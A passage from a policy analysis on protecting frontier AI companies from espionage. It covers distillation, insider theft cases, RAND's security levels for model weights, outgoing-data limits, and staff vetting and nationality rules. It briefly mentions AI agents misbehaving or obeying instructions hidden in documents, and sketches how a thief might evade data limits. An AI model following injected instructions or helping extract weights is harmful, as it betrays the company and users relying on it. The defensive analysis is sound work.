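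In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation against China-based AI companies. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), the copiers want to understand how a model reasons as well as collect its answers. The agencies' statement gives the claim more weight than a competitor's complaint alone would. But it establishes only that Chinese companies are copying outputs, which few people doubted by then, and not how much they gain.

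Estimates of that gain differ widely. Mahmood (2026), a policy researcher at the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that Chinese companies know they lack the capital, chips and international talent to compete directly with American developers. Feith warned the House Intelligence Committee, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that enough high-value outputs could let an adversary reproduce important capabilities without stealing any weights. Toner argued that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind, and noted that their scientists are inventive themselves.

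Toner's position seems closest to the public evidence. The numbers of accounts and exchanges show how hard the accused companies tried, but not how much they gained. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only those companies can do.

Stricter identity checks and usage limits would slow distillation, but Toner warned that many such measures would also flag legitimate customers. An account that sends thousands of similar questions may belong to someone copying the model or to a hospital sorting its records.

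### What was taken, and what might have stopped it

| Incident | What the person took or sought | Foreign state suspected | Control that might have stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Messages about how OpenAI develops its technology | None by OpenAI | Smaller audiences for technical discussion |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data centres | China, not proved at trial | Alerts on uploads to personal accounts |
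| Xuechen Li, xAI | Confidential files, as alleged | None | Alerts on copying by staff about to leave |
| Mercor, 2026 | Four terabytes of data | None named by Toner | Security checks on suppliers |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recorded meetings, as alleged | Saudi Arabia, not charged | Locked rooms and searches for devices |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Unknown | China, denied | Reporting of close foreign contacts to the board |
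| Impersonation, 2026 | Policy experts' email logins | China, denied | Security keys and a telephone call |
| Distillation | Answers from models | China-based companies accused | Identity checks and detection of linked accounts |

The first six rows cover incidents at AI companies, a chipmaker or a supplier. Two concern documents, one written messages, one recorded conversation and one training data. The sixth concerns Nvidia, and nobody has shown that the company lost anything. Officials suspected a foreign state in three of the six, but no court has found that one was involved.

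Large companies already use most of the controls in the last column somewhere in their business, and none of the controls depends on knowing which employees are spies. An alert on large uploads would have worked the same way whether Ding was acting for Beijing, for his start-up or for Microsoft. It might still have failed, since he disguised the files to avoid that kind of alert and Google had some monitoring. The weakness seems to have been that nobody reviewed his earlier uploads when the first warning came.

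A background check at hiring would probably have helped less. Ding worked at Google for three years before he began copying files, and the start-up seems to have become interested in him at around the time he began. Alfozan's case is harder to judge, because prosecutors say he exchanged messages with the Saudi royal throughout 2025, the year he joined OpenAI. A check might have turned up the contact, but talking to a member of a friendly country's royal family is not itself a sign of spying. Feith argued that after Ding's case, companies should watch for undisclosed affiliations as well as unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties. This is sensible if companies consider affiliations and activity together, as Google did when news of Ding's secret company led it to examine his uploads.

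### Compared with the cases against professors

In most of the China Initiative's research integrity prosecutions, investigators started with a person's ties to China and then looked for an offence. At OpenAI, staff found a physical device and then worked out who had been near it. xAI says it started from logs. Cases that start from a missing file or a planted device are less likely to single out an innocent person for having a foreign background, because investigators have evidence of an offence before they have a suspect.

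The AI company cases also involve actual secrets, whereas none of the research integrity defendants was convicted of stealing any. Ding's seven convictions for trade secret theft have so far survived. Toner described him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which is still true after his partial acquittal because that act also covers trade secret theft.

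Prosecutors have struggled to prove what a foreign connection meant in cases at AI companies, as they did in cases at universities. They treated Ding's talent programme application as evidence of loyalty to the Chinese state, as they had treated professors' appointments, but Chhabria wasn't persuaded. Ding apparently wanted to get rich from a start-up, and Bloomberg found the same motive in most of the China Initiative's economic espionage cases. Prosecutors would have lost little by charging Ding with theft alone. Their decision to charge Alfozan only with interception suggests they may have learned this, though they've said more serious charges could follow.

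The comparison makes the AI cases look a little stronger than they are. Only one of them has gone to trial, while courts have had years to find flaws in the cases against academics. Alfozan's prosecution could still fail, and the intelligence about Alice Huang may be wrong. In the Nvidia case, as in the academic ones, suspicion began with a relationship and nobody has identified a stolen secret. A more favourable comparison is Klaus Fuchs, whom the Venona codebreakers correctly exposed as a spy using evidence the public couldn't examine at the time.

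### Thefts that nobody has noticed

Six incidents are too few to support any percentage, and they include only thefts and breaches that were discovered and made public. A judge remarked on how feeble Ding's method was, and whoever bugged OpenAI wrapped the recorder in toilet paper. A trained intelligence service would probably do better. We can therefore learn more from these cases about careless insiders than about the most capable attackers, and we can't conclude from them that employees steal more than hackers do.

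The absence of stolen weights is especially easy to overinterpret. Suppose that *n* thefts of weights have taken place and that each has a chance *d* of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. The chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If each theft has a one in five chance (*d*) of becoming public and there have been three thefts, the chance that none became public is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. So a record with no known thefts of weights would be unsurprising even if there had been several. If nearly every such theft became public, the same record would be strong evidence that none had happened. Weights are large files on guarded servers, so companies may be more likely to notice their theft than the loss of a paragraph of text. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies has a good estimate of *d*.

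Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its 2023 breach. Disclosing a theft may alarm investors and customers, and the company may not know for certain what it lost. Officials may also keep quiet, for example to protect the source that told them about an intrusion.

Some people believe the hidden losses are already very large. Gladstone AI, a private firm that has worked closely with the US government, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI lab, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. It based this on interviews with lab researchers, executives, intelligence officers and hackers. These sources may well know of intrusions they can't describe in public, or they may be inferring theft from poor security. Without a named incident, outsiders can't tell which. The claim is plausible, given what RAND's experts said about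 state attacks that never become public, but the published evidence doesn't justify "almost certainly".

Which cases are known also depends on where people look. American officials expect espionage from China, so they are more likely to investigate a Chinese engineer's start-up than a similar one founded by a Canadian or French engineer. The recorder at OpenAI is useful evidence because the staff who found it didn't yet know whom to suspect. The trail led to a citizen of Saudi Arabia, a country that was barely mentioned in the warnings to Congress that July.

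## Technical and organisational protection of model weights

Linwei Ding took Google's secrets by copying files he was allowed to open, and an alert on his uploads might have stopped him. A company guarding model weights has to plan for insiders like Ding as well as hackers, burglars and compromised suppliers. RAND's 2024 study is the most detailed public guide to which defences stop which attackers. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which officials and journalists now use to describe how well a company guards its models.

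### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

The RAND team interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine categories. Some of the methods are familiar, such as guessing a password or exploiting unpatched software. Others include picking up a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, planting a backdoor in a supplier's product and, at the extreme, taking over the building by military force.

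RAND found real examples of most of these methods. Hackers broke into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, partly by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs about $180.

The specialists then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company. If a class scored above 1 on a method, RAND generally put the defence against that method in the level meant to stop that class. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could easily overlook them.

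| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second check at login, basic access controls, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer authorised people, hardened interfaces, approval by more than one person, sweeps for hidden devices |
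| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have several software flaws unknown to defenders ready to use. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

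The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined superpower. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a standard for certification. A company could also adopt almost every measure and still lose its weights through one forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server.

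### Fewer copies and fewer people

Extra copies of model weights have already led to leaks. RAND cites two cases in which a leading model's weights may have leaked permanently, involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither seems to have involved spies. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

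RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of monitored systems. Most other controls depend on this, since a company can't log or limit access to a copy it has lost track of. But keeping only one copy isn't realistic, because companies use weights for training, research, internal work and public services, and some customers run models on their own premises.

Reducing the number of people who can reach the file matters for a simple mathematical reason. Let *p* be the chance that a foreign service has recruited any one authorised person, and *n* the number of authorised people. If recruitments are independent, the chance that the service has at least one source is

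1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each authorised person has a one in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of being a source for an intelligence service. The service then has a 63 percent chance of having at least one source among 1,000 authorised people, and about a 5 percent chance among 50. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

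Requiring two people to approve any sensitive action means a thief needs an accomplice. In the same example, the chance that the service has recruited at least two people is 26 percent when 1,000 have access but only about 0.1 percent when 50 do. Two-person approval therefore adds much more protection in a small group. The calculation is optimistic, though, because a recruited engineer could point out a colleague with debts, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

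A hardened interface lets a company reduce the number of people who can copy the weights without reducing the number who can use the model. Researchers send instructions to a small program that runs the model and returns the results but has no command for copying the weights. RAND recommends that the program offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature may contain a mistake that an attacker can exploit. Administrators still have to maintain the program and its servers, and they need the closest supervision.

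### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are so large that a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. If the file has size *S* and the limit is *r*, copying it out takes at least

*t* = *S* / *r*.

If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights out of a network takes about 23 days. At 1 gigabyte per second, it takes 33 minutes. At RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), hardware enforces the limit, because an intruder who takes over a server could switch off a limit in its software. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced an early version of limits on outgoing data.

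The 23-day delay helps only if someone notices the theft in that time, and state intrusions often go undetected for years. An intruder could use a tenth of the allowance, which would take about 230 days but look more like normal traffic. An intruder could also shrink the file first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, which would take under six days to send at the full allowance, although the copied model would probably perform slightly worse. If the limit applied to each server separately, ten servers sending different parts of the original file would finish in just over two days.

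The limit on outbound data doesn't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive, and it barely slows distillation, since the copier collects answers that the company sends out on purpose. It also wouldn't protect a new training method, because a 10-kilobyte description would take a hundredth of a second to send.

The limit can also interfere with legitimate use. If a chatbot sends 4,000 characters a day to each of 100 million people, its output averages about 4.6 megabytes per second, so a total limit of 1 megabyte per second would cut off most of the service. The company could divide the traffic among several isolated groups of servers, each with its own limit, but each group would need its own copy of the weights.

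This trade-off may explain why RAND's specialists had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would badly disrupt customers without stopping thieves. The case for the limits is strongest when the public isn't using the model, such as when weights are in storage or a new model is still being tested.

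### Encryption during use, logs and outside tests

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and while sending them between machines. But a computer normally has to decrypt them in its memory to run the model, and an intruder with full control of the machine can read them there. Confidential computing closes this gap by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a protected area. It works in three steps:

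- The processor measures the software that someone has loaded into the protected area and signs the result.
- A separate server that holds the decryption key compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
- If they match, the server sends the key to the protected area. If someone has altered the software, it withholds the key.

RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. It still depends on the chip having no serious flaw and on the approved software being safe. If that software outputs the weights on request, encryption won't protect them.

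Logs help a company discover a theft in progress. At SL3, software continuously monitors for unusual behaviour and people review sensitive actions. Companies can add honeypots, which are fake targets that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. At SL4, hardware protects the logs so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. But logs help only if someone reads them in time, and in Ding's case nobody at Google did.

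Outside tests look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, though they cannot prove that none remain. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team to have access to the system's design and code, and to test what a malicious employee could do. At SL4, it wants testers to try to steal the weights. Companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes one such effort, in which Anthropic's model helped break into OpenAI's product.

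### Why algorithmic insights need more

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining five matching "insight security levels". These supplement the levels for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. A company that thinks spies are more interested in its weights than its methods might reasonably aim, for example, for SL4 for the weights and only the second insight level for the methods.

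Most of the measures above depend on the weights being one large file, so they do little to protect insights. Researchers can use a model without seeing its weights, but they can't work on an idea without knowing it. The remaining option is compartmentalisation, and each level from the second upwards divides information, staff and computer systems more strictly.

The two lowest levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal categories of secret information, separate networks for different work, and a programme for detecting malicious insiders, which a normal company could probably manage. The fourth and fifth would change daily life much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company at these levels might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and that some of these measures could take years to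 prepare.

These restrictions affect far more people than a locked server does. They would also do little to stop a spy in the small group developing the idea, as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos. A company would probably do better to reserve them for the few insights that would give a competitor a lasting advantage, and use the third level for the rest.

### Walled-off teams at OpenAI and Meta

Some companies have already begun separating their staff physically. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off certain areas, and it has separate public and private meeting rooms with different entry rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

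Such barriers protect insights more than weights, which are stored in data centres elsewhere. They make it harder to overhear a conversation or photograph a whiteboard, and they apply to everyone outside the team, whatever their nationality. But they depend on enforcement, as the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room suggests. RAND's SL3 includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, which would probably have shortened the time such a recorder could operate.

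Separation also prevents some useful conversations. Meta's other researchers may have ideas that those in the closed laboratory need, and neither group would know what it had missed.

### How secure the companies are

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had clearly reached SL3 by December 2026, according to assessments described in the Financial Times. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". If this is right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a capable state.

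Anthropic disputed RAND's assessments because RAND had no access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a fair objection to a precise grade, since outsiders can't easily tell how many people have access or how a company manages its encryption keys.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic classed sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could defend against these attackers. Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible because a company gains little by exaggerating its weaknesses. Its claim about competitors is less well supported, since it can't inspect their systems.

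*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, notes that Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. The company could also miss a fault in its weight security, which is a good reason for outside inspection. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists weight security alongside filters among its defences against chemical and biological weapons, since a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

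There is less evidence about the other companies. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it regards protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance", without claiming to have reached any security level. Its 2025 safety framework called for stronger security around more dangerous models but used its own categories instead of RAND's. The assessments reported in December covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but these are targets and don't show what protection the company has in place.

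### Government standards and the White House accord

RAND's levels incorporate existing government standards. SL3 includes rules that defence contractors follow for sensitive but unclassified information, and SL4 includes the strictest federal standard for unclassified cloud services. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top secret material. Companies must meet such standards when they handle the government's data, but not when they store their own weights.

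Federal policy on frontier models has so far been voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a 2 June order that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers and listed protecting American intellectual property among its aims. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for reviewing new models.

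Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that, during a 30-day review, submitted models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. These measures resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, but they apparently cover only the review period, so a spy could wait until it ended. Keeping the framework secret also makes it hard for outside experts to point out its weaknesses.

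On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House, titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models and keep them from hacking other systems. They also agreed to independent audits and to have an independent board committee review the controls. Duball does not mention any promise to protect model weights from theft.

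An auditor examining a company's internal controls could still look at weight security. But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". That arrangement would work badly for weight security in particular, because a competitor that inspects a company's defences learns how to get past them.

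*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility, not a business decision left to them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, likewise told the Financial Times that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". The economic argument for this is strong. If thieves use a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, the company bears only part of the loss, so it will tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

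Government involvement wouldn't guarantee good security, however. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies. A fixed list of requirements could also lead companies to meet those requirements while ignoring weaknesses specific to their own systems. The government could help most by providing what companies can't buy. Rosen suggests classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

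### What security costs in research speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see. These measures could slow development. There seem to be no published measurements of how much any of RAND's levels would slow an AI company. The historical evidence also helps little. Leo Szilard's claim that compartmentalisation delayed the Manhattan Project by eighteen months was one critic's estimate, and the wartime patent study measured the effects of keeping inventions secret from outsiders.

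We can at least work out how large a slowdown would be worth accepting. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign competitor, and a package of security measures slows its research by 10 percent. Over a year, the company loses 1.2 months of progress. If a successful theft would wipe out the whole six-month lead, the measures pay for themselves when they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by at least

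1.2 / 6 = 0.2,

or 20 percentage points. If they slow research by only 2 percent, a reduction of 4 points is enough.

The calculation includes only the company's lead. Counting the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with a stolen model would justify more security. But a thief who takes one model doesn't necessarily learn how to build the next, so the company might keep part of its lead, which would justify less security.

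The measures also differ greatly in how much they disrupt research. Removing spare copies of the weights, limiting outgoing data from storage and requiring two approvals for a bulk transfer hardly affect a typical researcher's day, while moving research onto an isolated network affects almost everything they do. RAND's specialists disagreed most about the disruptive measures, and a company could settle part of the disagreement by trying them on a few teams and comparing how much work gets done.

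### Attackers who use AI

RAND scored attackers on what they could do in 2024, and AI has since made hacking easier. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, offensive hacking by AI was the largest single reason for changes in Anthropic's own report, including its appendix on weight security.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI helps attackers at every stage of an intrusion, not just in discovering new software flaws. This lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

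Cheaper attacks matter partly because attackers can afford more of them. Suppose an AI agent could attempt to break into a well-defended company for $200, with a 1 percent chance of success (both figures are invented). One hundred attempts would cost $20,000, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and later ones may run into the same obstacle. But a criminal group that could afford hundreds of attempts would no longer fit comfortably in the class of attackers that SL3 was meant to stop.

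An attacker who breaks in to steal model weights must still move a very large file out without anyone noticing, so limits on outgoing data become more valuable as break-ins become easier.

Defenders have access to the same technology, and AI companies have an advantage because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. They can also study their own code and fix the flaws they find. But defenders have to repair a flaw on every affected system, including those of suppliers, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired system.

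Outside attack is probably now the larger danger to model weights, because hackers anywhere can try to reach the machines that store them, while a company can cut the number of employees with access to a few dozen. For insights, insiders probably remain at least as dangerous, because an employee can repeat an idea to a new employer without hacking anything. The two threats overlap in practice, because a hacker who steals an engineer's login can do whatever that engineer can. Limits on what each account can copy therefore protect against both.

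AI agents increasingly write a company's code and run its experiments, which makes protecting weights more complicated. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes weight security in its assessment of whether the model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe. An agent that misbehaves, or follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, has whatever access the company gave it. Background checks don't apply to agents, but data limits and second approvals work on them just as they would on human employees.

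## Vetting staff and restricting them by nationality

A company that limits access still has to decide whom to trust with it. It can check people's backgrounds and watch how they use its systems, or it can refuse access to everyone from certain countries. American AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad, especially from China, and could lose many of them by restricting access by nationality.

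### Where the researchers come from

The most useful data come from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo traced the education and employers of authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and two teams have since applied its method to the 2025 conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Both count people as Chinese if they took their first degree in China.

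| Share of authors at the 2025 conference | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 57 percent | About 50 percent |
| Working in China | 41 percent | 37 percent |
| Working in the United States | 34 percent | 32 percent |
| Of those working in the United States, with a first degree from China | About 42 percent | 35 percent |

The 42 percent is an inference from adding the rise of four percentage points since 2022 that Carnegie Endowment reports to an earlier figure of 38 percent. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites that earlier figure from the Paulson Institute, which ran MacroPolo. The gap between 42 and 35 percent is probably too large to be sampling error alone. The teams may have differed in how they treated authors whose education they couldn't trace.

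Neither study records citizenship, which most nationality rules depend on. A researcher with a degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing may have been an American citizen for ten years.

Conference authors also differ from the staff of AI companies. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many leading American researchers work at companies that publish little. It also examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one Chinese degree, though the list included marketing and design staff. By contrast, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

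CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 Georgetown University study, is the source of the often-quoted estimate that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. About 74 percent of the researchers it covered had held university posts, so the estimate is weak evidence about company staff. For younger researchers, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities.

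Most of the Chinese researchers who were established in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had first degrees from Chinese universities and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies. Ten had gone to China and three elsewhere. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent.

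The United States is doing less well at attracting new researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 69 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China, compared with 12 percent in 2019. A nationality limit would therefore make it harder to recruit from a group that is already becoming less likely to come to the United States.

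### How companies check and watch their staff

Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Neither company has published how many applicants its vetting rejects or how many employees its monitoring flags.

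In November 2026, Reuters compiled figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring. They show that OpenAI hired 22 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from nine the year before, as Ma reported. Anthropic hired the most, 33, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The totals don't show how many of the new staff investigate colleagues, because counterintelligence also includes tracking hackers outside the company.

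Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, describes a job advertisement for a senior security investigator at OpenAI, who must have eight years' experience and a US security clearance. The investigator would search computer logs and access records, interview people and check suppliers. The software for this work collects logs from across the company, monitors for sensitive data leaving it and flags sudden changes in a person's behaviour. In early 2024 OpenAI had advertised for an ordinary insider risk investigator with three years' experience.

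Like a polygraph, software that flags unusual behaviour will mostly flag innocent people, because few employees are spies. But the software monitors what people do with the company's files, and an investigator can often resolve a false alarm by reading a log, without confronting anyone.

Huxiu reports that some security officers want companies to examine employees' finances and social media and to use lie detectors. Debt can make someone easier to bribe, but many honest people have debts. Federal law already bars most private employers from using lie detector tests.

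Companies also have to make sure that applicants are who they claim to be. In the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In the best-known scheme of this kind, North Korean workers use stolen or borrowed identities to get remote jobs at American companies, mainly to earn money for their government, though some have also stolen data.

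A company can defend itself by meeting new staff in person, checking their documents and calling former employers on phone numbers it has found independently. These checks apply to everyone, whatever their nationality. They can't detect a recruited spy who applies under their own name, and Anthropic also warns in its filing that states or competitors could pressure people after they join.

### The case for limits, and the objections

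The argument for excluding Chinese nationals usually starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. On this view, a Chinese engineer at an AI company may be loyal to the company and still have a legal duty to help Beijing. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited the law in June 2026 when they urged the Energy Department to restrict Chinese nationals at its national laboratories, according to *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). Department data showed more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. The senators also introduced the GATE Act, which would limit laboratory access for people from adversary countries.

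The law probably adds little to what Chinese intelligence could already do. Spy services don't need a statute to press people for help, and they did so long before 2017. A Chinese court also can't easily punish someone who lives in California and never returns to China. The law is good evidence that Beijing feels entitled to ask for help, but it doesn't show how many people Beijing asks or how many agree.

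Pressure on relatives is a more serious concern, because it can work on someone who has settled abroad for good. An engineer whose parents live in China has more to lose by refusing to spy than one whose parents live in Ohio. But citizenship is a poor measure of this exposure, because a naturalised American with parents in Wuhan is just as exposed, and a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated may not be exposed at all.

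A company also needs employees to report approaches by foreign intelligence, and they are more likely to do so if they don't expect to lose their job or visa for it. The case against the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun depended on an engineer who had taken his money and then worked with the FBI. A company that treats every family tie to China as grounds for removal gives its employees a reason to hide both the tie and any approach.

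Supporters of limits can also argue that if a single theft could end a company's lead, keeping out one spy might justify excluding many innocent people. We can test this argument with invented numbers that favour a ban. Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, and 200 of them are Chinese nationals. Suppose each Chinese national has a one in 200 chance of being a source for a foreign service, ten times the chance for anyone else.

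| People who can copy the weights | Chance that at least one is a source |
|---|---|
| 1,000, including 200 Chinese nationals | 75 percent |
| 800, with no Chinese nationals | 33 percent |
| 50, including ten Chinese nationals | 7 percent |
| 50, with no Chinese nationals | 2 percent |

The ban helps a lot in this example, but cutting the group to 50 helps much more, even with the same mix of nationalities. It is also less disruptive, because the other 950 people keep their jobs and can still use the model through an interface. Once the group is small, adding a ban reduces the risk by only about five percentage points. The table also leaves out that a foreign service would probably respond to a ban by recruiting more people of other nationalities.

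Algorithmic insights are harder to protect, since a company can't always limit a method to 50 people. If 300 people have to know it, 60 of them Chinese nationals, the same assumptions give a 34 percent chance of at least one source among them, or 11 percent if the 60 are excluded. This is the best argument for a nationality limit on new projects, but on existing ones the 60 already know the method and, if removed, would take it to their next employer. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly argues that when an agency rejects a scientist's grant application on security grounds, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere.

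Nobody has measured the difference in risk, so the assumed tenfold figure may also be far too high. A limit on Chinese nationals would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, or to the Russian charged with stalking staff at the software company Palantir, a case Constantin mentions. Many of the defendants in Kim's study were accused of stealing for Americans.

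Even if Chinese nationals were ten times as likely to be sources, a ban would exclude 199 innocent people for every source.

### Recruits lost and rivals strengthened

Shunyu Yao, a Chinese physicist who had moved into AI, is one of the few AI researchers who have publicly linked their departure from a company to how it talks about China. He left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 and wrote in a blog post that about 40 percent of his reason was strong disagreement with what he called the company's anti-China statements. Anthropic had recently described China as an adversarial nation when it tightened limits on Chinese-owned customers. Yao believed most of his colleagues would disagree with that description. He said the other 60 percent mostly involved internal information he couldn't discuss.

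Yao's case shows that a company can lose a researcher over what it says publicly, even if it restricts no one's access. But he is one person, and he also gave other reasons for leaving. He went to another American-owned laboratory, so Anthropic lost more than the United States did. A different AI researcher, also named Shunyu Yao, left OpenAI the same year for the Chinese company Tencent.

There is more evidence that Chinese researchers feel uncomfortable than that they are leaving. The Economist reports that some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel the need to explain that they aren't corporate spies. It also reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The surveys and departure studies from the China Initiative years also found that more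 scientists felt afraid than left. No AI company has published its departures by nationality, so outsiders can't check whether the same is true at AI companies.

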